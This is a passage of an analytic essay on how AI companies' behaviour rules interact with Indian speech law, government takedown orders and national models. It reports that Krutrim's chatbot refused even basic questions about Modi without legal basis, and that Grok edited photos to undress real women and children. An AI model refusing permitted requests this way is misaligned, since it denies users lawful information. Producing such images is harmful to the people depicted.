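OpenAI's treatment of the highway speech is harder to defend. Its 2025 rule, which no user can override, prohibits "encouraging or promoting" illicit behaviour. Indian judges distinguish between advocating an unlawful tactic and inciting a crowd to use it, but OpenAI's wording covers both. The company's commitment to free debate gives the model a reason to write the speech, so two graders could reasonably disagree about whether it should. Lohia's 1954 speeches leave less room for disagreement because they directly urged farmers not to pay a lawful charge. The model would probably refuse to draft them, although the Supreme Court struck down the law under which the state prosecuted Lohia.

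A second root rule in the 2025 Spec directly affects elections by barring the model from helping anyone manipulate the political views of particular individuals or demographic groups. OpenAI's examples of forbidden requests include a question about how to turn Indian voters against the current administration. Asking that question is not an offence under India's criminal code, and Sinha's 1962 judgment on sedition protects strong criticism of the government. The model could still write a speech against the government for a general audience.

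OpenAI justifies the rule by the growing persuasive power of its models. The concern is reasonable, because a model could write a different message for each of several million voters, and Indian judges developed their doctrine for pamphlets and public meetings. But the example of "Indian voters" is badly chosen, because the phrase covers the whole electorate and a person who wants to change their minds may only be campaigning. OpenAI could allow campaigning and keep the ban on exploiting a neighbour's insecurities, another of its examples.

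The rule on hateful content could also block comedy. It prohibits insults against protected groups, with an exception for critical, analytical or educational uses that doesn't obviously cover jokes. A screenwriter who wants comic titles about a bribe-taking Brahmin officer might get a refusal, even though Justice Bhuyan's defence of film titles supports allowing them.

OpenAI and the courts also differ on how to establish intent. Indian speech offences often depend on intention, so a model applying them might ask what an insulting verse is for. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI forbids the model to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. If the purpose is unclear and no other rule prevents it, the model should usually assume good intentions and help. This is close to the burden of proof in *Shailabala Devi*, the pamphlet case, and users do not have to explain themselves. But the model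 also cannot ask in the few cases where one honest answer would show that a request is lawful.

### Unlawful speech that a company permits

The Kashmir map shows the opposite conflict, since a company's global rules would let a model draw it. Religious insult is another example. Suppose a user says they want the Indra verse to enrage worshippers at a temple. OpenAI's ban on insulting protected groups would not clearly apply, because the target of the joke is a god. Its rule against helping with illicit behaviour would apply if OpenAI treated section 299 as applicable law. In a country without such an offence, the same rule would let the model write the verse. A root rule meant to be the same everywhere would then produce different answers in different countries.

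Translation creates a less obvious conflict. The 2025 Spec allows the model to translate hateful text the user supplies. OpenAI reasons that the extra harm is small because the user already has the text and could translate it with other tools. But in a country with many languages, a translation can give a text a new audience. The Nagpur judges, whose standard of the strong-minded reader Justice Oka adopted, had considered that the newspaper had few readers, who knew English. A Hindi version of an English pamphlet against Muslims might reach a crowd that could not have read the original, and anyone who distributed it could commit the offence of promoting enmity.

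OpenAI's exception is still right for most users, because journalists, lawyers and police officers need accurate translations of offensive material. The rule on illicit behaviour should override it if the user mentions a plan to hand out the pamphlet before a march. But neither a company's rule nor a court's doctrine can help the model detect a plan that the user doesn't mention.

### When the law is unjust

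OpenAI accepts ordinary legal restrictions, but its red lines rule out taking part in persecution. The German legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch made a similar distinction in 1946, after the Nazi dictatorship. He argued that an unjust statute should normally prevail, because legal certainty has value, but must give way when its injustice becomes intolerable.

A threshold like this leaves most bad speech laws in force. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls argued that citizens of a reasonably just society should usually comply with unjust laws, provided that the injustice stays within limits and doesn't keep falling on the same people. Indian courts can strike down a speech law, as they did with section 66A, which is a reason to comply while a challenge is pending. That reason is weaker if police enforce the law mainly against one minority or against the government's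 critics.

The act that the law requires of a company also matters. Leaving out a map is a smaller wrong than denying a massacre or reporting the people who ask about it. OpenAI's rules partly reflect this difference. The 2025 Spec requires the model to disclose legal omissions and to avoid undermining users' ability to form informed opinions. Falsely denying a massacre would undermine that ability. Reporting users for their questions could amount to persecution or mass surveillance, and so cross one of the Spec's red lines.

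A ban on all criticism of the ruling party would be harder to classify. It would only require the model to leave things out, but it would surely erode participation in civic processes. OpenAI would have to decide whether to obey, fight the law in court or withdraw. OpenAI has explained that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a good argument against training a model to disobey laws the company dislikes. But OpenAI would still have to decide how to respond to the ban, since a rule against persecution is itself a moral judgment.

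Anthropic lets Claude act as a conscientious objector by openly declining tasks it considers seriously wrong. Claude could therefore refuse a government's demand for propaganda, but permission to decline would not help a citizen who wanted an illegal but harmless pamphlet, since Claude would have to write the pamphlet to follow its conscience.

A company has better options than secretly disobeying a restriction. It can apply the restriction only where the law requires it, tell users what is missing, refuse to state falsehoods and support a legal challenge. An Indian user could base such a challenge on Article 19, though a foreign company could not. Under the UN's non-binding 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, businesses should similarly comply with local law and, when it conflicts with international human rights, look for ways to honour those rights anyway.

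### Human rights law as a rival specification

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a human rights treaty that India joined in 1979, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart ideas of all kinds across borders. A state may restrict this freedom only by law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. Article 20 requires states to prohibit propaganda for war, as well as advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence.

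The UN's Human Rights Committee, a body of 18 experts that monitors the Covenant, explained Article 19 in General Comment 34 in 2011. It said that a state restricting speech must show a direct and immediate connection between the speech and the threat, which resembles the proximity test in Lohia's case. It gave states much less room to restrict speech about religion than the Indian Supreme Court did. The Committee considers blasphemy laws and other bans on disrespect for religion incompatible with the Covenant, unless they cover only the incitement described in Article 20. Even those laws may not favour one religion or punish criticism of religious leaders or doctrines.

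Section 299 would have trouble meeting this standard because it punishes malicious insult without requiring incitement. Punjab's sacrilege amendment would have more trouble because it protects one scripture and sets a seven-year minimum sentence.

In 2012, experts convened by the UN's human rights office in Rabat, Morocco, agreed on a threshold for incitement. Under it, a court should consider the context, the speaker's position, the intention, the content and form of the words, how widely they spread, and how likely and imminent the harm is. The Rabat Plan of Action reserves criminal punishment for the most serious cases. It recognises that other speech, even if intolerant, may justify a civil claim or no legal sanction.

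A developer could use these rules to filter local law. If *H* is the set of refusals that human rights law would allow a state to require, the model would refuse *C* ∪ (*L* ∩ *H*) instead of *C* ∪ *L*. It would follow a local prohibition on incitement but not one on mocking a prophet. To reduce *C* as well, the developer would have to apply the same standards to its own rules. David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, recommended in 2018 that internet companies base their content rules on human rights law.

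Most countries have joined the Covenant, so a company that adopted it would not have to invent a standard or export American law. Users and governments could argue with the company in terms they already know. The Covenant would also protect minorities in countries whose own courts do not. Of the four requests, it would support writing the speech, the verse and the poem. It would justify refusing the chant as a call to violence that threatens other people's rights, even if a court could not establish the religious hatred that Article 20 requires.

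India's government could reply that, when it joined the Covenant, it declared that it would apply the clause on restricting speech in conformity with Article 19 of India's own Constitution. India has also not accepted the separate protocol that lets individuals take complaints to the Committee. General Comment 34 is influential but not binding. A company that relied on it to ignore section 299 would be putting the Committee's opinion above a ruling by five Indian judges, without the consent of Indian voters.

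The objection is weaker when international law is used to interpret Indian rights instead of replacing them. In *Vishaka*, the Supreme Court relied on the UN convention against discrimination towards women when it wrote its rules on sexual harassment. A developer could similarly use the Covenant where Indian doctrine is unsettled, for instance to read section 152 as requiring a direct connection with violence or secession. The developer would have to present that reading as its own until a court adopted it.

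Vagueness is a more practical problem. The Covenant's grounds include public order and morals, which are about as broad as India's, and "hostility" in Article 20 is not much clearer than "ill-will" in section 196. International bodies also disagree about religious insult. In *Otto-Preminger-Institut v. Austria* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the seizure of a satirical film to protect the feelings of Catholics in Tyrol. The court was applying the European Convention on Human Rights, which has a similar clause to the Covenant's. General Comment 34 supports the opposite conclusion. A model told to follow "international human rights law" would have to choose between these positions.

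The Rabat threshold also depends on the audience, the speaker's influence and the likelihood of harm, which a chatbot rarely knows. In an experiment by Raina and colleagues, setting out an expert's method did not improve GPT-5.4's predictions of European rulings, which gives little reason to think that more legal steps would make up for missing facts. Human rights law is therefore more useful as a guide for the people who write and review a model's rules than as the rules themselves.

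### Foreign companies and a nation's speech

India's government could argue that who makes these rules matters more than their content. The argument that elected legislators have a better claim than a company's staff to make such rules is even stronger when the company is foreign. Any OpenAI employee can propose changes to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text. The public can send feedback, but nobody in India can vote those employees out or make them give reasons to a judge.

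A private company's preferences matter much more when a few companies supply the models people use to write speeches, petitions and school essays than when there are thousands of publishers. If these companies share a rule, a user cannot avoid it by switching models. Over time, the rule could narrow what people in another country find easy to say, without a debate in that country's legislature. The rule on persuading Indian voters goes further, because it limits the help citizens can get in removing their own government.

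India also has a historical reason to object, because its colonial rulers used the sedition law against leaders of the independence movement. Independent India itself chose to keep a version of that law, perhaps unwisely. On this view, self-government includes the right to make and correct mistakes about speech, and even a better rule set by OpenAI would take that right away.

OpenAI could reply that declining to write a speech does not amount to governing a country, since the user can write it unaided or run a freely downloadable model. A foreign publisher is also free to turn down an Indian author. This reply works well for a verse or a film title, but it is less convincing for someone who writes poorly in the language of officials and depends on a chatbot to draft a complaint against them.

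The argument shows that a company needs a stronger reason to limit another country's political speech than to limit instructions for building a bomb. It does not show that foreign companies should write whatever Indian law allows, because a nation's right to make its own speech rules does not include a right to someone else's help with a call to shoot people. OpenAI's concern about manipulation justifies its rule only as far as the rule covers manipulation. A ban on deception, like the one in Anthropic's Usage Policy, interferes less with Indian politics because it covers fake accounts and hidden sponsors whatever their message.

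The argument also does not give an Indian government the power it denies to OpenAI. Indians have limited their own government's power over speech, and Article 19(2) requires it to restrict speech through law. An official who privately asked a foreign company to suppress lawful speech would be imposing a rule that neither Parliament nor a court had made.

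## Gemini, Grok and X in India: executive orders without a court ruling

Indian officials have dealt with foreign chatbots through advisories, notices and private conversations, and no court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's political answer broke Indian law. This creates a risk of state capture, which here means that a government uses a model's rules to serve those in power in ways that the law, as interpreted by independent courts, does not allow. A company could promise that its model follows Indian law but in practice do whatever ministries and police ask.

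### Gemini's answer about Modi

In February 2024 a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies that way, and mentioned the BJP's Hindu nationalism and its treatment of dissent and minorities. It was more guarded when asked the same about Donald Trump. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister for information technology, wrote on X that the answer broke the IT Rules, the 2021 regulations that set the duties of online services, and several provisions of the criminal code, which he did not name. Google replied that Gemini could be unreliable on political topics and that it had acted quickly to fix the problem.

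It is hard to find an offence in Gemini's answer, which was far milder than the criticism that Sinha's sedition judgment protects. Criminal defamation is a closer fit, but it exempts good-faith opinions about a public servant's official conduct. The complaint about unequal treatment is stronger, since a model should not be frank about one leader and evasive about another. But Article 19(2) does not cover political imbalance, which is a matter for Google's own policy.

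On 1 March, weeks before a general election, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) told platforms in an advisory to get the government's explicit permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. They also had to label such models and make sure their AI did not permit bias or threaten the integrity of elections. Start-ups protested, and Chandrasekhar said the advisory was meant for large platforms. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that kept the labels and dropped the permission requirement.

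The advisory could not lawfully restrict speech by itself, but Google had good reason to avoid another dispute. On 12 March it announced that Gemini would stop answering some types of election questions in India, although no statute or court required this. Google had already planned similar limits for elections in other countries, so the dispute over Modi cannot fully explain the decision.

### Grok's political answers

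A year later the same ministry faced Grok, a much less cautious chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which bought the social network X in 2025. *Unfiltered with Grok* (Kapoor, 2025) describes how a satirical account asked Grok whether Modi or the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi was more honest. Grok picked Gandhi, citing public perception and Modi's record on transparency. Users then asked it about politicians' degrees, communal violence and the economy, and some of its replies included Hindi swear words.

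Kapoor put her own questions to Grok, which called the BJP and its allies the biggest threat to India's democracy. It also described free speech as "on life support", but added that courts sometimes pushed back by quashing police cases over poems. (The Supreme Court had quashed the Pratapgadhi case less than two weeks before Kapoor's article.) Some of Grok's facts were wrong. It said communal violence had fallen 7% since 2017, but Kapoor found that cases fell until 2019 and rose in 2020, and that one research centre had counted an 84% increase in 2024.

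Kapoor cites a report that the ministry was "in touch" with Musk about Grok's language. Officials said at the time that they had not sent a formal notice, and neither the ministry nor xAI answered her emails. The public cannot tell whether officials objected only to the swearing or also to the politics. A private conversation leaves no order for a judge to review. But Grok still gave Kapoor harsh answers after the reported contact, so there is no sign that officials had stopped it from criticising the government.

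### The notice over Grok's images

Around the end of 2025, users discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real women, and sometimes of children, to remove or reduce their clothing. On 2 January 2026 the ministry ordered X to take down the unlawful images, review Grok's safeguards and report back within 72 hours. It warned that X could lose its safe harbour, which protects it from liability for what its users post. The ministry found X's first reply inadequate. On 11 January government sources said X had admitted lapses, blocked about 3,500 items and deleted over 600 accounts. X later announced it would block such edits wherever they were illegal.

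The ministry's legal position was much stronger than it had been with Gemini. The Information Technology Act punishes the publication of obscene images and of sexual material involving children, and decency is one of the grounds in Article 19(2). The victims also needed help quickly. But besides the removal of particular images, the ministry asked for changes to how the model worked, and the Act does not clearly give it the power to demand those changes. Few people would object in this case, but the ministry could send a similar letter telling a company to stop its model from calling a politician authoritarian.

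### The 2026 changes to the IT Rules

On 10 February the ministry amended the IT Rules, with effect from 20 February. The takedown duties now expressly cover synthetic content, according to Bar & Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI generated content* (2026). Platforms must label it, and News On AIR's *Govt sets 3-Hour deadline for social media platforms* (2026) adds that they may not let anyone remove the labels. The ministry also cut the time for obeying a takedown notice from 36 hours to three. The ministry said it was targeting deepfakes and impersonation, but Outlook Business' *Social Media Platforms Get 3 Hours to Remove Unlawful, AI Content* (2026) reports that the deadline covers all unlawful content, including posts that people wrote themselves.

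These rules apply to intermediaries, meaning services that carry other people's information. A chatbot composes its own answers, so it may not be one. ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026) reports that in July the government told Parliament that whether a service is an intermediary depends on its nature and functions. If Gemini is not an intermediary, Google has no safe harbour to lose over Gemini's answers. But Google also owns YouTube, which depends on safe harbour, so a dispute with the ministry about one product could make the company nervous about another.

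On 30 March the ministry proposed a larger change, which would require intermediaries to comply with its advisories, clarifications and other directions (MeitY, *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments*, 2026). ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) explains that until then no rule had made safe harbour depend on obeying an advisory, and platforms could contest one or delay without penalty. The law firm Khaitan & Co (2026) points out that under the draft each direction would have to be in writing, state its legal basis and scope, and be consistent with the Act. Those limits would probably have ruled out the permission requirement of March 2024, because the Act contains no licensing scheme for AI models. In August an official said the ministry might bring this part of the draft into force separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion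 of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

### Blocking orders and takedown notices

The government has two legal routes for removing online content. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets it order a service to block information for reasons such as sovereignty, state security, friendly foreign relations and public order. Defamation and decency are not on the list. The ordinary procedure has four steps:

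1. A ministry, state government or agency asks a designated officer at MeitY to block particular information.
2. The officer tries to identify the person who posted it or the service that hosts it, and gives them at least 48 hours' notice to appear before a committee of officials or reply.
3. If the committee recommends blocking and the ministry's top civil servant approves, the service must comply. Refusal can lead to up to seven years in prison.
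4. A separate committee, also made up of officials, reviews the orders and can reverse them.

In an emergency, the ministry can block the information first and send the case to the committee within 48 hours. Requests and the action taken on them must be kept strictly confidential. Sharma (2026), in *How Free is Free Speech in India?*, reports that MeitY issued about 27,000 blocking orders from 2014 to 2020 and that the review committee did not reverse any. Officials were probably not right every time, and people who never saw an order could not point out its mistakes.

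The other route, section 79(3)(b), removes safe harbour from a service that fails to act after the government notifies it of unlawful content. Ignoring a notice is not itself a crime. A prosecutor or claimant would still have to prove that the content was unlawful and that the service was liable for it. A company confident that a post is lawful could keep it online and defend it in court, but it has only three hours to decide, and a mistake could make it liable for a user's post.

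Many of these notices go through Sahyog, an online portal that central agencies and state police can use to send notices directly to companies. The Home Ministry's cybercrime centre set up the portal, according to Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) quotes criticism that this route is faster and simpler than section 69A but has no hearings, independent committee review or public disclosure.

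In 2026 X forwarded two notices to the journalist Sachin Gupta. Singh reports in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* that one concerned a video of Hindu pilgrims blocking the highway from Delhi to Haridwar, which police in Muzaffarnagar said promoted violence. As reported, Gupta's post showed a blockade without urging anyone to join it, so the Supreme Court's public order tests would almost certainly protect it. Gupta said that inspectors had sent both notices and that their superiors knew nothing about them. Since November 2025 the IT Rules have allowed only senior officers to issue these notices, which in the police means a deputy inspector general or above. If Gupta's account is right, the police broke this rule, which was meant to prevent careless requests.

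### The conditions in *Shreya Singhal*

The 2015 judgment that struck down section 66A and drew the line at incitement also upheld section 69A. Justice Nariman relied on the section's safeguards. The government had to consider blocking necessary, could act only on the grounds listed in the section, and had to record its reasons in writing so that they could be challenged in court. He also noted that the procedure gave authors a hearing if officials could identify them.

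He upheld section 79(3)(b) only after narrowing it. A service has to remove content only after a court order or a government notification, and only if the unlawful act relates to a ground in Article 19(2). Otherwise, he reasoned, companies such as Google and Facebook would have to judge millions of private complaints. His ruling protects companies from users who demand removals, but much less from a government that does, because an official's notification is enough without a judge's order.

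Verfassungsblog's *The Digital Public Square meets the Digital Baton* (2024) criticises the judgment for assuming that people would have adequate chances to contest takedowns. In practice the government did not publish its orders or always warn the users affected, so an author might be unable to read the written reasons for a takedown and use them to contest it.

### *X Corp v. Union of India*

Twitter, as X was then called, first challenged blocking orders issued under section 69A in July 2022. The Karnataka High Court dismissed that case in 2023 and ordered the company to pay costs. According to Verfassungsblog, the court thought notices and objections were too slow for a medium in which a blocked user can open a new account in seconds. The court also deferred to the government's view of which posts were dangerous.

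In March 2025 X brought a new case against Sahyog and section 79(3)(b). According to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*, X argued that section 79(3)(b) states when a service loses its protection and gives officials no power to order anything blocked. X said officials who want a post blocked have to use section 69A and follow its safeguards.

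Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed the challenge on 24 September 2025, for several reasons:

- X is a foreign company and cannot claim rights that Article 19 gives only to citizens.
- *Shreya Singhal* dealt with an older set of IT Rules, and the 2021 Rules need their own interpretation.
- Social media needs regulation, and Sahyog serves the public by helping officials and companies to deal with cybercrime.
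- X obeys a takedown law in the United States, so it has no good reason to resist one in India.

The point about citizenship is sound, but it doesn't answer X's other argument, that the Act gave officials no such power, which a foreign company can also make. The point about the older rules is the weakest, because Nariman was interpreting section 79(3)(b) of the Act itself. Parliament has not changed that section since, and a ministry cannot undo the Supreme Court's reading of a statute by rewriting the regulations under it. The comparison with American law also doesn't address X's complaint, which was about the procedure for takedowns, not about having to remove anything at all.

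X appealed to a larger bench of the same court. DigiPub News India Foundation, an association of digital news publishers, also appealed, so the case no longer depends on a foreign company's rights. On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court paused both appeals and two petitions in Bombay while it considered the government's request that it hear all four cases itself. The Bombay High Court then adjourned its petitions indefinitely on 11 September, according to Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra’s Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die*. The stay did not suspend Sahyog, so officials can keep using the portal even though the Supreme Court has not decided whether it is legal. LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026) reported that in August X was asking the Gujarat High Court to modify a direction to join the portal.

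### Musk's standard and X's conduct

In April 2022, while he was buying Twitter, Musk wrote that by free speech he meant "that which matches the law". He opposed censorship that went far beyond the law, and argued that people who wanted less free speech would ask their governments to pass laws restricting it. If Grok followed this standard in India, it would be allowed to criticise Modi, but not to alter photographs to make people appear undressed.

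X's record in India mostly fits the statement, but only if "the law" includes executive orders that no court has examined. In January 2023, the government had Twitter and YouTube block links to a BBC documentary about Modi. In April, Musk told the BBC that his company couldn't go beyond a country's laws, and that he would rather comply than see his staff go to prison. In February 2024, during farmers' protests, X announced that it was withholding accounts and posts in India under executive orders it disagreed with. It said it could not legally publish the orders.

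The case against Sahyog relies on a different meaning of "the law": the Act as the Supreme Court read it in 2015. A company can consistently obey an order while asking a court to cancel it, and X deserves some credit for suing when it could have complied quietly. But Musk's standard gives no guidance for the years before the court rules, when the order and the law may require different things.

His democratic argument is also weaker in India than it sounds. Verfassungsblog observes that the government made its main changes to online speech law through regulations and left the Act unchanged. Voters elected the government that wrote those regulations, but their representatives did not debate the three-hour deadline as a bill.

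### From one order to a rule for every user

Blocking orders and takedown notices suit a social network because each post has an address, but a chatbot's future answers do not exist yet, so an order cannot point to them. Section 69A covers information that a computer has "generated", but it only lets the government block public access, and an answer in a private chat is not clearly public. To satisfy officials about future answers, a company would have to write a general rule.

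Suppose X receives the notice about the pilgrims' blockade and removes the video. To avoid another notice, an engineer then adds a line to Grok's system prompt telling it not to discuss pilgrims who block roads. The police complained about one post, but the new line affects every Indian user who asks about the subject, including a resident who wants to know whether the road is open. The line has no expiry date, and users cannot see it. The company can truthfully say that it added the line because of a request under Indian law, although no Indian law forbids the discussion.

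There is no public evidence that xAI or Google has turned a notice into a rule in this way. Outsiders would find such a rule hard to detect, because system prompts are often hidden and blocking orders are confidential. Gemini's election limits show how a company could produce a similar result without any order, by restricting a whole subject to avoid trouble. An Indian company that depends on the state for computing power might need even less persuasion to do the same.

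A specification can reduce the risk by stating what each kind of official document can change:

| Document | Effect on the company | What the model should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory | None by itself, unless the March 2026 proposal takes effect | Keep answering, and treat the advisory as news |
| Notice under section 79(3)(b) | Possible loss of safe harbour for the named content | Withhold only that content while a lawyer checks the notice |
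| Order under section 69A | Duty to block the named information | Withhold only that information, and tell users that a legal restriction applies |
| Court order | Duty to comply | Follow the order and cite it where possible |

The company should also record who sent each document, which legal ground it relies on and when somebody will review it. Confidentiality makes it harder to notify users, but X's announcement in 2024 shows that a company can disclose that orders exist without publishing them. OpenAI would have to disclose at least that much to keep its promise to tell users what type of information is missing.

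If the ministry's March proposal takes effect, the first row of the table will have to change for any chatbot that counts as an intermediary. The instruction "Follow Indian law" would then cover advisories that officials can issue without a vote in Parliament, and a lawyer would have to check each one against the Act and Article 19(2).

### Speed, scale and child safety

The government's best argument is that courts are too slow. The Supreme Court took twelve weeks to end the Pratapgadhi case, which was quick for a court. A fake video of a politician released the night before an election, or of a temple on fire, can do harm within hours. A girl whose classmates are sharing a fake nude of her needs it removed the same day. About a billion Indians are now online (Hairsine, 2026, *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms*). Even a small share of abusive posts would overwhelm the courts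 if a judge had to examine each one before it was removed.

Defenders of the rules can also argue that companies have not earned the right to decide for themselves. X could have stopped Grok from undressing women in images before the ministry wrote to it. Ministers, unlike Musk, also answer to Parliament and to voters.

These are good reasons to let officials act before a hearing when the harm is urgent, but they don't justify denying a hearing afterwards or hiding the order from the person whose post has disappeared. They are also much stronger for some content than for other content. A reviewer can usually recognise a sexual image of a child at once, and no context would make it lawful. Whether a video of a blockade promotes violence depends on the audience and the circumstances, which a reviewer can rarely establish in three hours.

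The scale of these restrictions is also a reason for more checking, not just more speed. Singh reports that Meta restricted over 41,000 pieces of content in India in the second half of 2025, or about 220 a day, nearly three times as many as a year earlier. The total does not show how many restrictions were justified, but at that volume even a small error rate would affect several lawful posts every day.

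### Limits on the executive

The executive sometimes backs down or loses in court. The ministry dropped its permission requirement for AI models within two weeks. In 2023 it had changed the IT Rules so that a government unit could label online claims about the central government's business as false, and services that kept such claims online risked losing their safe harbour. The comedian Kunal Kamra and others challenged the change, and the Bombay High Court struck it down in September 2024. This ruling is the strongest counterexample to capture, because the court stopped the government from judging what people said about it.

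The Supreme Court's refusal in September 2026 to order the removal of anti-government posts is weaker evidence. A man from Ahmedabad had asked the court to have platforms remove posts that tended to stir up the public against communal harmony, national integrity or judicial independence. Jain (2026), in *Supreme Court Rejects PIL To Remove "Anti-Government" & "Anti-Judiciary" Social Media Content*, links the petition to anti-government content that circulated after protests in Delhi and several state capitals. Chief Justice Surya Kant and two other judges declined to hear the petition. "You can pursue your alternate remedies," the Chief Justice told the petitioner (The New Indian Express, *SC rejects plea for identifying, removing, blocking anti-national content on social media*, 2026).

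The refusal kept the Court from becoming another source of takedown orders, and a model should not treat the petition's broad categories as law. But the judges are not reported to have called the posts lawful. Deccan Chronicle's *SC Dismisses Plea Seeking Removal Of Communal, ‘Anti-Judiciary’ Online Content* (2026) reports that Kant told the petitioner to take his complaints to the authorities, who can use section 69A or Sahyog without going to a judge.

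In December 2026 the ministry made a useful concession by issuing an advisory that asks platforms to show affected users the government's takedown notices, including the alleged violation, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). Gupta could challenge his notices only because X had forwarded them, and more people may now be able to challenge theirs. The advisory does not cover orders under section 69A. It would also do little for someone whose chatbot has declined to discuss a subject because of an earlier notice, since that person has no post to take down and so would not receive a copy of the notice.

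## Krutrim and Sarvam: national models close to the state

The ministry that sends notices to Google and X also helps pay to train India's national models, and public bodies are among their customers. A company in that position could make its model avoid subjects that displease ministers without receiving an order. This second route to state capture is harder to detect because there is no notice to forward, publish or challenge in court.

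### Money, processors and customers

MeitY's IndiaAI Mission has a budget of ₹10,370 crore, a little over $1 billion. By July 2026 the government had identified 20 proposals for Indian models to support, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Much of the support is a discount of up to 40% on the cost of GPUs, the processors that train and run models. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, cite ThePrint's finding that by October companies and groups building foundation models had received about 83% of the committed computing subsidy, while researchers, students and fellows had received 0.8%.

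| Developer | State support | Other money | Main language models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru | ₹246.72 crore in money and computing power | $345 million raised in 2026 | 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, with a trillion-parameter model planned |
| BharatGen, a group of universities and institutes | ₹989 crore | Little reported | 17 billion parameters, in 22 languages |
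| Krutrim, part of the Ola ride-hailing group | Not among the 12 organisations the mission had selected by February 2026 | Its founder and private investors | Krutrim V2 and an adapted DeepSeek, both from early 2025 |

The Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), a government publicity note, reports Sarvam's award and describes its work for the governments of Odisha and Tamil Nadu and for the authority that runs Aadhaar, the national identity system. Sarvam has announced that Maharashtra will give Sarvam's AI assistant, Indus, to about 2,500 officials for tasks such as policy research and drafting replies. In June 2026 the central government was expected to convert its computing subsidy into 1–2% of the company's shares, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*.

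Sarvam trained its models on 4,096 Nvidia GPUs, which Yotta supplied under the mission, according to Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment*, which also reports BharatGen's award. Krutrim now presents itself mainly as a cloud computing provider and made its first annual profit in the year to March 2026, according to Rediff's *How Krutrim Became India's First AI Unicorn* (2026).

These models have a small share of the market. Two of the 257 models on sale worldwide in August 2026 came from India, according to Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026), and American and Chinese models handled almost all of India's AI work. National models matter more in government offices and public services, where officials and citizens may not be able to choose a different model.

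### Public documents on permitted speech

None of the three developers appears to have published a behaviour specification. The Press Information Bureau describes Sarvam's models as "aligned with national objectives" but does not explain what those objectives require of an answer about politics or religion. Outlook Business' *Sarvam Launches Indus Chat App as Interface for its AI Models* reports that Sarvam promised at the launch to work on alignment with Indian needs. When the government chose Sarvam to build a national model, the company wrote about reasoning, voice and Indian languages, but not about permitted speech. A funding agreement or state contract might contain a clause on the subject, but none appears to be public. Citizens could request these contracts under the Right to Information Act, although officials can withhold commercial secrets.

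BharatGen's leader, Ganesh Ramakrishnan, told the IIT Madras magazine Shaastra that sovereign AI should reflect "India's own philosophical traditions and social realities". Those traditions include Hindu scriptures and the work of B. R. Ambedkar, who chaired the Constitution's drafting committee and denounced the scriptures for justifying caste. A specification would have to settle whether the model helps a user who wants to denounce the scriptures as Ambedkar did.

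The nearest thing to a written rule is the technical account that Sarvam published of Sarvam-M, a 2025 model based on the French company Mistral's Mistral Small. Sarvam gave the model what it calls character training:

1. Other companies' models wrote answers to a large set of prompts. Sarvam found that DeepSeek R1, from China, wrote the best answers in formal Indian languages.
2. Llama 3.3, an American model, searched the answers for bias about political entities, ideologies, regions, cultural groups, nationalities and races. It flagged about 0.5% of them.
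3. Sarvam replaced the flagged answers. It used R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek that the American company Perplexity had retrained to remove Chinese censorship, or changed the prompt to ask for a particular cultural tone.
4. Llama picked out about 5% of the prompts as needing an Indian context, such as questions about customs or schools. Sarvam regenerated those answers with a prompt that, in its own words, "induces the desired bias".

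One flagged answer to a question about American election districts stated China's policy of not interfering in other countries, and Sarvam was plainly right to replace it. But Sarvam lists only the categories of bias and does not explain how Llama should distinguish bias from criticism, so a reader cannot tell whether an answer calling Modi authoritarian would also have been replaced. Political questions may themselves be a small part of the training data, so the 0.5% figure is less reassuring than it looks. Llama's instructions served as part of Sarvam-M's behaviour specification, although no court, legislature or user had seen them.

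### Krutrim's refusals about Modi

In February 2025 Krutrim announced that it would offer its own version of DeepSeek R1. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group, compared Krutrim's version with myShakti, a chatbot that Yotta had built on a smaller DeepSeek model. He also ran the two original DeepSeek models on platforms outside DeepSeek's own service. He asked each question twice.

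| Subject | Krutrim's DeepSeek | Yotta's myShakti |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narendra Modi | Refused, even when asked who he is | Listed criticisms, including authoritarian leadership |
| Decline in the press freedom index | Refused when asked about India | Answered about China when the question named no country |
| China's politics and human rights | Answered in detail | Repeated Chinese government positions on Xinjiang and Taiwan |
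| The border between India and China | Called the contested areas disputed and jointly occupied | Assigned one contested area sometimes to China and sometimes to India |

The original DeepSeek gave detailed answers to many of the questions about India that Krutrim's version refused, so Krutrim had added the refusals. Yotta seems to have left the Chinese model as it was.

Krutrim's restriction had no basis in even the most cautious reading of Indian law, because no Indian speech offence covers telling someone who the Prime Minister is. The police in the Pratapgadhi case could at least point to words in the poem that they found provocative.

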